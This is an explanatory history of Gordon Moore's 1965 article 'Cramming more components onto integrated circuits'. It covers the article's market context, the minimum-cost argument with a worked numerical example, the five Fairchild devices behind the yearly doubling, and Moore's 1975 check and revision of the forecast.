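# Gordon Moore's 1965 article "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits"

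## What Moore was asked to predict, and for whom he wrote

*Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* is a four-page article by Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed the research laboratories of the California chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. The trade magazine *Electronics* published it on April 19, 1965. Moore argued that at any time there is a number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest to make (the minimum-cost complexity). He put this number at 50 in 1965 and judged that it had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten more years, and predicted 65,000 components per chip for 1975. The yearly doubling later became known as the first version of "Moore's law", though it takes up only one paragraph and one graph in the article.

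### Chips and circuits of separate parts

The components of a circuit include transistors, which do the switching in a computer; resistors, which limit current; diodes, which let current pass one way only; and capacitors, which store charge. Moore counted all four, as he explained in a later talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). Retellings often change his 65,000 components to 65,000 transistors, which is a larger claim.

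To build a conventional circuit, an engineer bought the components separately and wired them together. In an integrated circuit, or chip, the manufacturer makes all the components and their connections at once on a single piece of silicon.

The method that made this practical came from Fairchild, and Moore describes its development in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology in the Early Days* (1998). Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon covered by a layer of silicon oxide. Workers coat the oxide with a light-sensitive film, shine light on it through a patterned mask and etch holes in the oxide to match the pattern. In a hot furnace, impurities then diffuse through the holes and change how the silicon underneath conducts. Fairchild made its first planar transistor in 1959 by doing this twice, then using a third mask to open holes for the contacts and a fourth to shape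 the aluminum on top.

The physicist Jean Hoerni contributed the new idea in this planar process, which was to leave the oxide on the silicon afterwards. Most people in the field thought the oxide was contaminated and had to be removed. But it protected the sensitive lines where differently treated regions of silicon meet at the surface. In Fairchild's earlier transistors, a loose particle inside the housing could disrupt these lines, and a technician could trigger the fault by tapping the transistor with a pencil.

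Robert Noyce, who was one of Fairchild's eight founders, like Hoerni and Moore, found a second use for the oxide as insulation under aluminum strips connecting the components. He also worked out how to isolate neighboring components electrically within the silicon. With his scheme, Fairchild could cut complete circuits from a wafer. Previously, it had cut wafers into individual transistors and sealed each one in its own metal can, and customers had wired them together.

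That piece is the die (plural dice). The manufacturer seals it in a package, a housing with metal leads that connect it to the rest of a machine. Yield, the share of circuits that work, worries a chipmaker more than a transistor maker because one bad component can spoil everything else on the die. In 1961, Fairchild introduced its first family of chips, Micrologic, which offered five simple logic functions. One of the earliest chips held four transistors and six resistors.

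### The market in 1965

Moore recalled in 1998 that those first chips were expensive and performed no better than ordinary circuits. Their advantage was small size, and the early customers were mostly military contractors. The computer that flew to the moon on the Apollo missions used one of the Micrologic circuits, a three-input NOR gate (its output is on only when all three inputs are off).

In April 1965 Moore told the readers of *Electronics* that integrated circuits were already established. He wrote that new military systems could hardly do without them, and that Apollo had shown that a whole integrated circuit failed no more often than the best single transistors. Most commercial computer makers, he said, had machines with chips in design or early production, and these machines cost less and performed better than conventional ones. The one exception he conceded was linear circuits,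 which amplify or otherwise handle continuously varying signals. The military was still the main buyer of integrated versions, which were expensive and available in too few varieties.

Moore's later accounts are much less optimistic. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), his chapter in the book *Understanding Moore's Law*, he wrote that a chip in 1965 cost significantly more than the same circuit in separate parts, too much for commercial systems. But the historian David Brock, writing in the Computer History Museum's *CORE 2015* (2015), says that by 1963 Fairchild's simple digital chips were already cheaper to make than the parts they replaced. Both accounts can be right if Brock means Fairchild's costs and Moore means the price customers paid, and they may also have had different chips in mind. Still, Moore had chips to sell when he wrote the optimistic sentence about computers in the 1965 article,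 and the machines it described had barely reached production. Walter Isaacson writes in the same issue that in 1964 Noyce decided to sell Fairchild's simplest chips for less than they cost to make, so that equipment makers would build them into new products and volume would bring the cost down. That decision suggests that demand for the chips was still weak.

Integrated circuits met resistance for reasons besides price. Many engineers wanted to design their own circuits, and Moore recalled in 1995 that they thought the semiconductor industry should supply the transistors and diodes and leave the rest to them. In 2006 he also listed their technical reasons. Engineers could measure each transistor and resistor when the parts were separate, but they could test a chip only as a whole. Chips also performed worse, partly because of unwanted electrical effects between components on the same piece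 of silicon. Critics also doubted that yields would ever be high enough for a steady supply.

### From a book chapter to a magazine article

Moore had been working on an answer since at least 1963, when he made the cost argument, without any rate of growth, in a chapter on semiconductor integrated circuits for Edward Keonjian's book *Microelectronics*. On December 2, 1964 he spoke to the San Francisco section of the Electrochemical Society (ECS) on "The Evolving Technology of the Semiconductor Integrated Circuits". In his abstract he promised to review the technology, extrapolate it into the future and indicate how far it would revolutionize electronics. In *Moore's Law*, the ECS says he announced a doubling every two years in that talk. This looks like hindsight, because the two-year figure dates from 1975, when Moore revised his forecast, and his abstract gives no rate.

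An earlier version of the article survives as a nineteen-page Fairchild paper titled *The future of integrated electronics*. The Computer History Museum's catalog dates it to 1965, but *1965*, the museum's page on the origins of Moore's law, dates it to 1964. Moore's recollections suggest the earlier year. He told ECS that the December talk came right around the time he was writing the article, and his 2006 chapter again placed the writing in 1964. His patent notebook might have settled the date, but the volume for 1963 to 1965 is missing from the set the museum received in 2012.

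It is also unclear whether Moore wrote *The Future of Integrated Electronics* before the magazine's request. The museum describes the paper as an internal document, meant to get Fairchild's customers to adopt the newest chips in their computers. According to an online chip-history archive that reproduces Moore's draft, he wrote it for *Electronics*. The museum's own quotation from the paper slightly supports the archive's account. It gives the paper's aim as predicting "the development of integrated electronics for perhaps the next ten years", the same period the magazine asked him to cover. That sentence is not in the printed article. The other visible change is the title, which went from Moore's sober original to "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits".

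For the 35th anniversary of *Electronics*, its editors asked a handful of experts to forecast their fields. They asked Moore to predict the future of the semiconductor components industry up to 1975. The magazine had started in 1930 for managers and technical people, according to Intel Free Press' *The $10K Search For 'Moore's Law' Magazine* (2015). The editors ran Moore's article under the heading "The experts look ahead" and introduced him as one of a new breed of electronic engineers trained in physical science. They followed his article with one by a NASA official on research for space.

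### Three other forecasts

Others in the industry also made predictions. In 1964 the IEEE, the engineers' professional institute, put executives from six companies on a panel in New York, and Moore recounted their forecasts in 2006. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. A logic gate is a small circuit of a few components that carries out one step of yes-or-no logic. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a fully processed wafer to cost $10.

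At the time, Moore found Haggerty's number huge but perceptive. He thought Knowles's was ridiculous, since Fairchild was struggling to produce a handful. The three forecasts are absurd together, because 750 million gates at 250,000 per wafer would take only 3,000 wafers, and at $10 each the entire industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to manufacture. Moore later judged that the error was mostly Haggerty's, whose figure was far too low. The industry did achieve what Knowles foresaw. Moore also accepted Hogan's forecast, provided one allows for inflation and compares cost by area, because later wafers were much larger than the one-inch discs of 1964. He did not adjust for wafer size when judging Knowles's forecast, though a larger wafer also makes 250,000 gates easier to achieve, and he did not say when the industry reached that number.

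Moore's prediction of 65,000 components looks moderate beside Knowles's figure. In the 1965 article, Moore estimated that existing techniques could fit 250,000 components in a square inch. A one-inch wafer, with an area of about 0.8 square inches, would therefore hold about 200,000 components, and each gate needs several. On wafers of that size, Knowles's figure would require several times the density Moore thought existing techniques could achieve. However, Moore's components, unlike Knowles's gates, all had to work together on one chip.

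### A sales argument and its readers

Moore wanted the article to change the reputation of chips. In a 2005 conversation with Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who coined the phrase "Moore's law", Moore said that people saw integrated circuits as an expensive technology that only the military could afford, but he could see in the laboratory that this was changing (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005). He told AP the same year that the accuracy of the plot was not his main objective.

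Moore's recollections deserve some caution because they came forty years later, after the forecast had made him famous, but the article supports them. Its subtitle opens with falling unit cost, and much of the rest addresses doubts a buyer might have about the yield, heat and design cost of large chips. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, attributes the emphasis on cost to competition from separate parts, which could do the same jobs as chips in 1965. Manufacturers therefore had to care first about which was cheaper. They generally believed they could develop the production techniques for anything profitable.

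The museum's catalog entry for the draft describes the audience more bluntly as Fairchild's customers, whom the forecast was meant to interest in more complex chips for their next systems. The historian Christophe Lécuyer likewise calls the article a sales argument, one that became a planning target at Fairchild and then at Intel, which Moore co-founded in 1968. A computer maker may buy most of the chips for a new design some years after starting work on it, so a curve of future chip costs gives it a reason to design for more complex chips now. A seller who has shown customers that curve then has good reason to keep to it.

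Accounts differ on how much notice the article attracted. Lécuyer says that it was widely read. Brock finds "little evidence" that it made much of a splash, though he puts the magazine's readership in the tens of thousands and names Mead among the influential people who passed the message on. Intel's own history, *Moore's Law*, agrees with Brock that the importance of the forecast was not apparent when it came out in an "ephemeral trade journal". Intel did not own an original copy until 2005, when it offered $10,000 for one and a British engineer found his under the floorboards. The scarcity of copies is weak evidence that the article went unnoticed, because readers of *Electronics* tended to throw the magazine away when they had finished it, as a former Intel manager told Intel Free Press.

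Lécuyer and Brock may not disagree much, since tens of thousands of engineers could have read the forecast in an anniversary issue without leaving any record of it. The stronger claim, that the forecast helped make itself come true, needs better evidence than readership. Isaacson's first example is Noyce's below-cost pricing, but Noyce decided on that in 1964, before the article was published. Brock points to Moore himself, who was certain of his view and acted on it at Intel, first with highly complex memory chips and then with microprocessors, which put a computer's whole processor on one chip.

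## Why there is a cheapest number of components per chip

Moore's forecast for 1975 was about the chip with the cheapest components, not the largest chip that could be built. A manufacturer can always add more components, as Semiconductor Digest points out, but then fewer of the chips work and each working component costs more. Moore drew this trade-off as a set of U-shaped curves, and the lowest point of each shows the number of components per chip at which each component costs least.

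Moore explained in 1995 that he expected the most complex chip at any time to be only slightly more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component, because costs rise so steeply beyond that minimum. This assumes that buyers care mainly about cost. A military buyer who has to save weight in a missile might pay for a much more complex chip.

### The two sides of the curve

On the left side of the U, the cost per component falls as components are added, because a chip with twenty components needs about the same package and the same piece of silicon as a chip with ten. Moore wrote that for simple circuits, the cost per component is therefore nearly inversely proportional to the number of components. If the package costs a dollar, each component's share is ten cents on a chip with ten components and five cents on a chip with twenty.

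Cost per component rises on the right side of the curve because yield falls. More components eventually need more silicon, and a larger area is more likely to contain a fatal flaw. LibreTexts' *Yield* illustrates this with a wafer that has six defects. If the wafer holds 21 dice and each defect lands on a different one, 15 dice work, a yield of 71%. If engineers make the same circuit 30% smaller in each dimension, the wafer holds 46 dice and 40 of them work, a yield of 87%. The wafer costs the same to process either way, so larger dice cost more, both because fewer fit on a wafer and because a higher share of them fail.

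As a chip gets more components, the growing waste from defects eventually outweighs the saving on the package, and the cost per component starts to rise. Better processing leaves fewer defects, so the manufacturer can add more components before the cost rises, and the minimum cost per component is lower.

Moore put the lowest cost per component at about ten components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. For 1970, he expected it at about 1,000, provided manufacturers could produce such chips in moderate quantities, and he expected each component to cost a tenth as much as in 1965. Doubling 50 every year would have given 1,600 components by 1970.

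A fall in the cost per component to a tenth in five years is 37% a year, as the economist Kenneth Flamm calculates (Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). He attributes the fall to packaging. If packaging dominates the cost of a chip and stays constant, ten times as many components means a tenth of the cost for each. But Moore's own figures go from 50 to 1,000 components, a factor of twenty, so at a tenth of the cost per component, the whole chip would cost twice as much in 1970 as in 1965. Moore seems to have expected the silicon to become a larger share of the chip's cost.

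### A worked example

Moore's article has curves but no formula. The following one is an illustration and not his own model:

cost per component = P/n + s·e^(n/m)

Here n is the number of components, P is the cost of the package, s is the cost of the silicon for one component, and m is the number of components that contain one fatal defect on average. If fatal defects occur independently, the share of chips with none is e^(−n/m). Dividing the silicon cost by this share spreads the cost of the defective chips over the good ones. The formula also assumes that the manufacturer tests the dice and packages only those that work.

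The table uses P = 100 cents, s = 0.74 cents and m = 50. The last column repeats the calculation with a tenth as many defects (m = 500). All costs are in cents per component.

| Components | Share of chips that work | Package | Silicon, including waste | Total | Total with a tenth of the defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 10.0 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 37% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
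| 100 | 14% | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.5 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 1.6 |

At ten components, the package makes up 92% of the cost and defects hardly matter. This fits Moore's remark that chipmakers in 1965 had no incentive to improve yields. At 50 components, where the cost per component is lowest, the silicon costs as much as the package. At 200, the silicon costs eighty times as much as the package.

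With a tenth of the defects, the minimum moves to about 210 components and 1.6 cents, a large improvement but still well short of what Moore forecast for 1970. If the package still costs a dollar, the formula puts the minimum at 1,000 components and 0.4 cents only when m is 3,000 and s is about 0.2 cents. Fatal defects per component would have to be 60 times rarer, and the silicon for each component would have to cost less than a third as much. Packing the components more tightly helps with both, because a smaller component uses less silicon and is less likely to contain a defect. The exact multiples depend on the formula, but Moore was clearly counting on much better manufacturing.

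### The objection that yields would vanish

The critics who doubted yields based their case on a calculation that Moore recalled in 2006. Only 10 to 20% of the transistors made at the time worked. For a circuit with eight transistors, the critics raised 0.2 to the eighth power, which gives about one working circuit in 390,000. If the formula above uses their 20% for every component, the cheapest number of components per chip is two.

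The calculation is valid only if each transistor fails independently of its neighbors. The lithography specialist Chris Mack says in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that transistors do not fail independently, because a single defect the size of a transistor can destroy two adjacent ones. According to Mack, the share of eight-transistor chips that worked was similar to the share of single transistors that worked. Moore had written much the same in 1965, when he said that the yields of ordinary integrated circuits were comparable to those of individual devices.

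Mack's explanation requires flaws that are large or clustered, since tiny flaws scattered at random would hit neighboring transistors independently. Clustering leaves many more dice without flaws. If 100 flaws land at random on 100 dice, about 37 dice have no flaws. If the same flaws come in pairs and each pair hits a single die, about 61 have none. Later chips provide good evidence of clustering. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* tested a model of it on data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Dice that passed their first test but came from a bad region of the wafer were more likely to fail early in use.

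However, neighboring components cannot always fail together, because then adding components would never reduce the yield and there would be no cheapest number. Failures on real chips are somewhere between independent and always shared, so the right side of the true curve probably rises less steeply than the formula's curve.

IBM was the most important customer to doubt integrated circuits. According to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), it was the largest private buyer from every major semiconductor company in 1960, yet it decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers. It shipped its first computer with them in 1969, five years after the start-up Scientific Data Systems did, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that IBM made its own hybrid circuits instead. A hybrid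 combines separately made parts in one unit, so the manufacturer can discard a bad transistor before it spoils anything else. Hybrids would make sense for a company worried about yield, though IBM may have had other reasons for choosing them.

Murphy (1964), at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made a more careful calculation than the critics did. *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits* calculated the cost per component for a chip of identical components, allowing for assembly costs and for defect densities that vary from chip to chip. Four months before Moore's article appeared, Murphy too found a minimum cost per component. It occurred when the chip was between about 20 and 60 mils on a side (a mil is a thousandth of an inch), depending mainly on the density of small defects. He thought that integrated circuits could cost about a tenth as much as separate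 transistors.

But Murphy advised against large chips. If a system needed more components in one package than the cheapest chip could hold, he preferred to wire several small dice together. Moore agreed on the mechanism and reasoned from the same kind of cost curve, but he recommended the opposite because he was asking where the minimum would be in ten years. That depended on how quickly manufacturers could get rid of defects, which cannot be determined from a cost curve for a single year.

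### Room, yield, heat and design

Moore also argued that nothing fundamental stood in the way of a chip with 65,000 components. He calculated the space it would need from the tolerances of 1965, which let a manufacturer place transistors two mils apart. A two-mil square could instead hold a resistor or a few diodes. That gave 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. Flamm stresses that this forecast did not depend on smaller features. The chips would have been about half an inch across, so Flamm exaggerates when he compares them to mini-pizzas, but a one-inch wafer has room for only one square chip of that size. Such a chip would have about 70 times the area of the largest chip in Murphy's range.

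The weak point in Moore's arithmetic was his assumption that the wiring would waste no space. He pointed to work already under way on stacking several layers of metal. Scientific American's *Large-Scale Integration in Electronics* reported in February 1970 that engineers could connect more than 1,000 transistors in a circuit a tenth of an inch square, or roughly 100,000 per square inch. That was less than half of what Moore had thought possible with the methods of 1965, even though devices had since shrunk by a factor of ten. The count leaves out other components, but it suggests that wiring and gaps took up a good deal of room.

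Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100%. As a chemist, he compared chipmaking with chemical reactions, where thermodynamics often limits the yield. He knew of no such limit for chips, and he thought engineering effort would be enough, without new research or new processes. Yields were still far below 100% in the mid-1970s. Slomovic reports that typically about 26% of a mature type of logic chip survived every stage of production, and 9% of the 1103, then a new memory chip. Most of the failures showed up in the electrical test on the wafer, before manufacturers had paid to package the chips. By 2015 yields had risen to 80 or 90%, according to IEEE Spectrum. Moore was right that there was no barrier, but the engineering took decades. His cost argument required only that yields keep improving.

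Heat looked like a more serious problem. Moore conceded that a fast computer of the day would glow brightly if it were shrunk to the volume of its components. He gave two reasons why a chip would not. A chip is flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. And most of the power goes into charging the wires and other parts that store charge, which are much smaller on a chip. He added that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit of area. According to Mack, each generation of smaller transistors was faster and used less power until the early 2000s, when transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off. Heat did become a major limit, but long after the period Moore's forecast covered.

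Moore was least confident about the cost of design. His curves cover manufacturing, while designing a chip costs the same for a hundred copies as for a million. He suggested spreading this cost over many identical chips, or finding flexible methods of engineering large ones. He wrote that automated procedures could "perhaps" turn a logic diagram into a finished chip without special engineering. He also said it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged chips, which is close to Murphy's advice.

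Electronics World put the cost of tooling for a new chip at $10,000 or more, a large sum at the time. Spread over 10,000 chips, $10,000 adds a dollar to each, as much as the package costs in the worked example. This would raise the minimum cost in that example from 4.0 to 5.8 cents per component. A large circuit also tends to suit fewer customers than a simple gate, so its tooling cost is spread over fewer chips. By 1988, Slomovic writes, computer-aided design was essential for laying out a chip, but progress in automating design had been slow, and the growing number of components required enormous amounts of computer time.

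### Did the cost fall to a tenth?

Electronics World reported that in 1965 Fairchild sold its μL914, a chip with four transistors and six resistors, to manufacturers for 99 cents, or about ten cents per component. The same parts cost $1.50 when bought separately, and about $6 once wired and packaged. But the chip's ten components were well below the 50 at which cost per component was lowest. Fairchild's prices are also a poor guide to manufacturing cost, which is what Moore forecast, because Noyce had decided to sell the simplest chips at a loss.

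A figure for 1970 is harder to find, partly because chipmakers kept their yields secret. An unsourced text reposted in an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, says that the basic chips for Apollo cost $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969, a fall of 31% a year. Since the later chips could do more, the fall for a given amount of circuitry would have been steeper. This is roughly in line with Moore's 37%, but the source is weak and the price is for military-grade parts. Sales figures offer some indirect support. According to History of Computer Communications, total shipments grew from $79 million in 1965 to $312 million in 1968 while the government's share fell from 72% to 37%, so commercial buyers evidently found the prices acceptable. None of this shows that the minimum cost per component fell to exactly a tenth, and the forecast remains plausible but unconfirmed.

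The evidence for later decades is much better. Flamm reports that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year for memory chips and 37.5% for microprocessors between 1975 and 1985, almost the rate Moore had projected for the late 1960s. But the reason had changed, because by 1975 packaging was a small part of the cost of an advanced chip and processing the wafer was most of it. Manufacturers could no longer save much by sharing a package among more components, so they made the components smaller. Moore estimated in 2006 that the price of finished silicon had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre while the number of transistors per acre kept rising.

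Flamm estimates that halving the area of a component every three years would by itself cut costs by 21% a year. Prices fell by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995, and he attributes much of the difference to ingenious designs that kept memory chips small. The cheapest number of components per chip also kept rising, but mostly because components were packed more densely. According to New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies*, the cheapest die size had stayed at 100 to 150 square millimeters for years. That is at least forty times the area of the largest chip in Murphy's range.

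By 2015, it was already uncertain whether the cost per transistor would keep falling. Mack wrote that over the previous decade, finer patterns had raised the cost of processing a given area of silicon by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year. At those rates, a transistor became about 17% cheaper each year, less than half of Moore's original rate. If processing costs kept rising at that pace, transistors would stop getting cheaper once the yearly shrinkage slowed to about 9%. Mack thought that people might look back on 2015 as the year when transistors began to get more expensive. His figures end in 2015, so they don't show whether transistors are still getting cheaper in 2026.

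## How five devices gave 65,000, and what 1975 showed

The graph behind Moore's yearly doubling has five unlabeled points, and for more than fifty years historians did not know which devices they stood for. A memo that Harry Sello, who had worked for Moore at Fairchild, kept until his death in 2017 helped identify them. Moore had sketched seven rectangles on it and noted the device types. *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts* (Laws, 2019) describes how Laws recognized the part numbers from Fairchild's 1960s catalog. The rectangles matched a photograph of chips that Sello had prepared for a talk by Moore in 1967, and the first five seemed to match the years on the 1965 graph.

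### Five points on a straight line

Laws counted the transistors and resistors in each device, and EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* lists the results. He had to infer the 1963 device, because the chip in the photograph has 33 components and the point on the graph stands for about 18. His best candidate had ten transistors and eight resistors. It is a half shift register (half of one stage of a circuit that stores bits and passes them along). He suggests Sello could not find one and photographed a more complex chip instead.

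| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Base-2 logarithm | Doubling yearly from 1 in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1962 | Three-input NOR gate | 7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register (inferred) | 18 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter, which counts to ten | 58 | 5.9 | 64 |

Some details remain uncertain. Moore recalled in 1995 that the first chip on the graph had four transistors and six resistors, a total of ten components, not seven. The 1959 device was a single transistor and counts as one component, but sources disagree about which transistor it was. EEJournal says it predates Fairchild's planar process, while Moore and Laws say it was the first planar transistor.

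The vertical axis of the graph shows the base-2 logarithm of the number of components, which is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number. Each step up the axis is a doubling, so anything that doubles at a steady rate forms a straight line. Moore's points lie close to a line that starts at 0 in 1959 and rises one step a year. The line reaches 6 in 1965, or 64 components, and 16 in 1975, or 65,536 components, which Moore rounded to 65,000.

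### How much depends on the line

The article's numbers are not quite consistent. Doubling yearly from 50 components in 1965 overshoots Moore's 1,000 for 1970 and, as Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004), gives only 51,200 for 1975, short of Moore's 65,000. The 1975 mismatch arises because Moore's line passes through 64 in 1965, not 50. But that line overshoots the 1970 forecast by even more, giving 2,048, about twice Moore's figure.

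The estimate of 1,000 components by 1970 seems to come from a different argument. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, observes that the article contains two arguments, one from the cost curves and one from existing chips, which Moore presented as the cheapest of their day. According to Moore, "a plot of costs" suggested the 1,000. The lowest points of his cost curves, at 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, imply growth of 71% a year, while going from 50 to 1,000 by 1970 takes 82% a year. Reaching 65,000 by 1975 would then have required 130% a year. Moore probably did not mean to forecast that acceleration, since he had two rough estimates and did not reconcile them.

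The next table shows how the forecast for 1975 changes with the method. A least-squares line is the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, measured here on the logarithmic axis.

| Method | Components in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Least-squares line through the five devices | 64,000 |
| The same without the 1959 transistor | 68,000 |
| The same five, but with 10 components for 1962 | 61,000 |
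| The same five, but with 33 components for 1963 | 83,000 |
| From 58 in 1965, at the growth rate of 1964–65 | 12,000 |
| From 50 in 1965, at the growth rate of the cost curves, 1962–65 | 11,000 |

Doubts about individual devices hardly matter. The first device was arguably not an integrated circuit, but leaving it out raises the result by only a few thousand. The choice between trusting the whole line and trusting the latest trend matters much more. The number of components grew by 157% in 1963, 89% in 1964 and 71% in 1965, so a pessimist could have seen a slowdown in the same five points.

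Even if growth were certain to follow a straight line, a ten-year extrapolation from five points would not be very precise. The usual 95% prediction interval runs from about 21,000 to 197,000 components. Moore said in 1995 that he had not expected much precision.

The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* also notes how few data points Moore had. All five devices came from Fairchild, so they could reflect what the company happened to design as much as what was cheapest to make. Tuomi adds that one of the circuits was still under development. But chipmakers kept their yields secret, so Moore could hardly have known what number of components was cheapest for a competitor.

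Fairchild's next two chips support Moore against the pessimist. Sello's photograph also shows a 1966 shift register with 125 components and a 1967 chip with about 264. Moore's line gives 128 and 256 for those years. The agreement is good, but it isn't an independent test, because Sello chose the chips to illustrate the trend for Moore's talk, and the 1967 count is Laws's estimate from a photograph.

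### What Moore found in 1975

Moore, by then at Intel, checked his forecast in 1975, the year it was for. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, a talk to an engineering conference, Moore (1975) reported that the complexity of integrated circuits had approximately doubled every year since their introduction. The highest point on his new graph was a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device (CCD) memory chip. A CCD memory holds each bit as a small packet of electric charge and moves the packets along a row of electrodes. It needs no electrical contacts inside the array, so the electrodes can be as close together as the manufacturing process allows.

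Moore plotted the chip at about 32,000 components, and he stated that figure explicitly in 1995. He evidently counted two components per bit, which gives 32,768 (2^15), half the forecast of about 65,000 (2^16).

Even so, Brock writes in the Computer History Museum's magazine that chips did contain 65,000 transistors by 1975, and the museum's page on the origins of Moore's law says that technical advances made the projection come true. The 1975 talk may have caused the confusion. In it, Moore said that complexity "should have increased about 65,000-fold" under yearly doubling, then used that number in his calculations instead of the actual chip's count. Tuomi calls this a "logical hat-trick" and says that the 1965 prediction was wrong.

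Taken literally, Moore's prediction of 65,000 components was wrong, but only by one doubling, or a single year on his line. The count rose from 58 in 1965 to 32,768 in 1975, which means it doubled about every 13 months instead of every 12. Moore predicted growth of about a thousandfold, and the actual growth was more than five hundredfold, which is a good result for a line through five points.

A more conventional chip also gives the forecast some support. According to Tuomi, Intel also introduced a 16,384-bit DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) in 1975, and DRAM became the standard main memory of computers. This kind of DRAM has one transistor and one capacitor for each bit, so the chip had slightly more than 32,768 components, including its control circuits. Elsewhere, Tuomi says such chips became available in 1976. Moore's line had reached 131,000 components by then, so if the later date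 is right, the DRAM was two doublings behind.

Microprocessors were much further behind. Intel's 8080, which Tuomi credits with starting the personal computer revolution, had 4,500 transistors, about 7% of 65,000. Moore's line had passed 4,500 in 1971. His forecast came close only for memory chips. They were the easiest to fill with components because a memory chip repeats one small cell thousands of times, while a processor has many different parts that engineers have to design and connect.

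### Where the growth came from

Moore also used the 1975 talk to divide the growth since 1959 into its causes. The area of the largest dice had increased about 20 times, and finer lines had increased density about 32 times. Lines were 25 micrometers wide in the first integrated circuits of 1961 and 5 micrometers wide in the CCD memory. Together these two factors account for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100, needed to reach 65,000, to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he mainly meant that engineers wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components.

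Because the real chip had 32,768 components, the factor for cleverness should be about 50. That is still the largest of the three factors, but by a smaller margin than Moore said. He told his audience in 1975 that cleverness had contributed more than either larger dice or finer lines. In 1995 he attributed about 60% of the progress to those two together. Their combined factor of 640 fits that estimate, since it is 62% of the way from 1 to 32,768 on a logarithmic scale.

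The breakdown fits poorly with one claim in the 1965 article. Moore had argued that the dimensions then in use were small enough to fit 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch. The industry instead made its components much smaller and put them on a smaller die. Moore's trend lines imply that a leading die in 1975 measured about 35,000 square mils, roughly a seventh of the area he had allowed, and that finer lines had increased density almost ninefold since 1965. At 1965 dimensions, a quarter of a square inch of the CCD memory would have held about 28,000 components.

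With the best design of 1975, the old dimensions would have taken Moore a little less than halfway to 65,000 components. This rough estimate comes from fitted lines and leaves out yield, which would have been poor on such a large die. Still, it suggests that his claim about space was too optimistic but not absurd. The CCD memory, which came closest to his ideal of wasting no space on wiring, did not exist in 1965.

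### Whether the test was fair

The 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but the 1975 check used the most complex chips on sale. Tuomi says that Moore implicitly changed the meaning of his forecast. Moore's answer is that cost per component rises steeply past the minimum, so the most complex chip should have only slightly more components than the chip at the minimum. But he gave no cost curve for 1975 to support this, and the CCD memory is poor evidence for it. Intel discontinued that memory within months, according to Tuomi, so it was probably not the cheapest way to make components.

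Tuomi instead dates a chip to when manufacturers shipped the most units, assuming that its cost is lowest then. By that measure, the 16,384-bit DRAM perhaps belongs in 1983, and Moore's forecast was wrong by most of a decade. This seems too harsh, because sales depend on demand as well as manufacturing cost, and Intel had introduced a memory chip with four times the capacity in 1979. The right date for the cheapest components is probably between 1975 and 1983, but narrowing it down would require the manufacturers' cost figures.

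The second objection is that Moore's 1975 graph is missing data. Mollick points out that it has a group of points from the early 1960s and another from around 1970, but no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the possible limit. Mollick concludes that Moore plotted only chips near the limit, and that the line would look much less regular with the missing years filled in.

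According to Tuomi, Moore thought the industry had run into two problems in those years. Packages had too few connections for very complex chips, and complex chips tended to be unique. Moore remembered discussions about how to design several hundred new types a week and make only 10 to 100 of each. He thought the industry never solved these problems but got around them with calculators and memory chips, which sold in huge numbers. This bears out his 1965 worry about the cost of design.

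The 1966 and 1967 chips in Sello's photograph lie almost exactly on the line, which complicates Mollick's criticism. Moore had two points for the gap and did not use them. He may not have regarded the 1967 chip as a comparable product, because it was a set of 32 logic gates that Fairchild made in advance and then wired to suit each customer, which was one way around the design problem. Chips near the line were evidently rare during the gap.

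Moore's defense is that his line marked a limit on what the industry could make, and that most chips would fall short of it. By 1979 he said so openly. In his paper of that year, which Tuomi discusses, most of the Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components that the limit allowed. Forecasting a limit is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the 1965 article and harder to refute, because a chip below the limit does not count against it. The 1975 check shows that the industry could make a chip with about half as many components as Moore had predicted, but not that this was the cheapest way to make them.

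### The 1975 revision

Moore's breakdown also gave him a reason to expect slower growth. He saw no obstacle to larger dice or finer lines for several years. But a CCD memory had hardly any unused surface left, so he thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. He concluded that by the end of the decade, complexity would double about every two years instead of every year.

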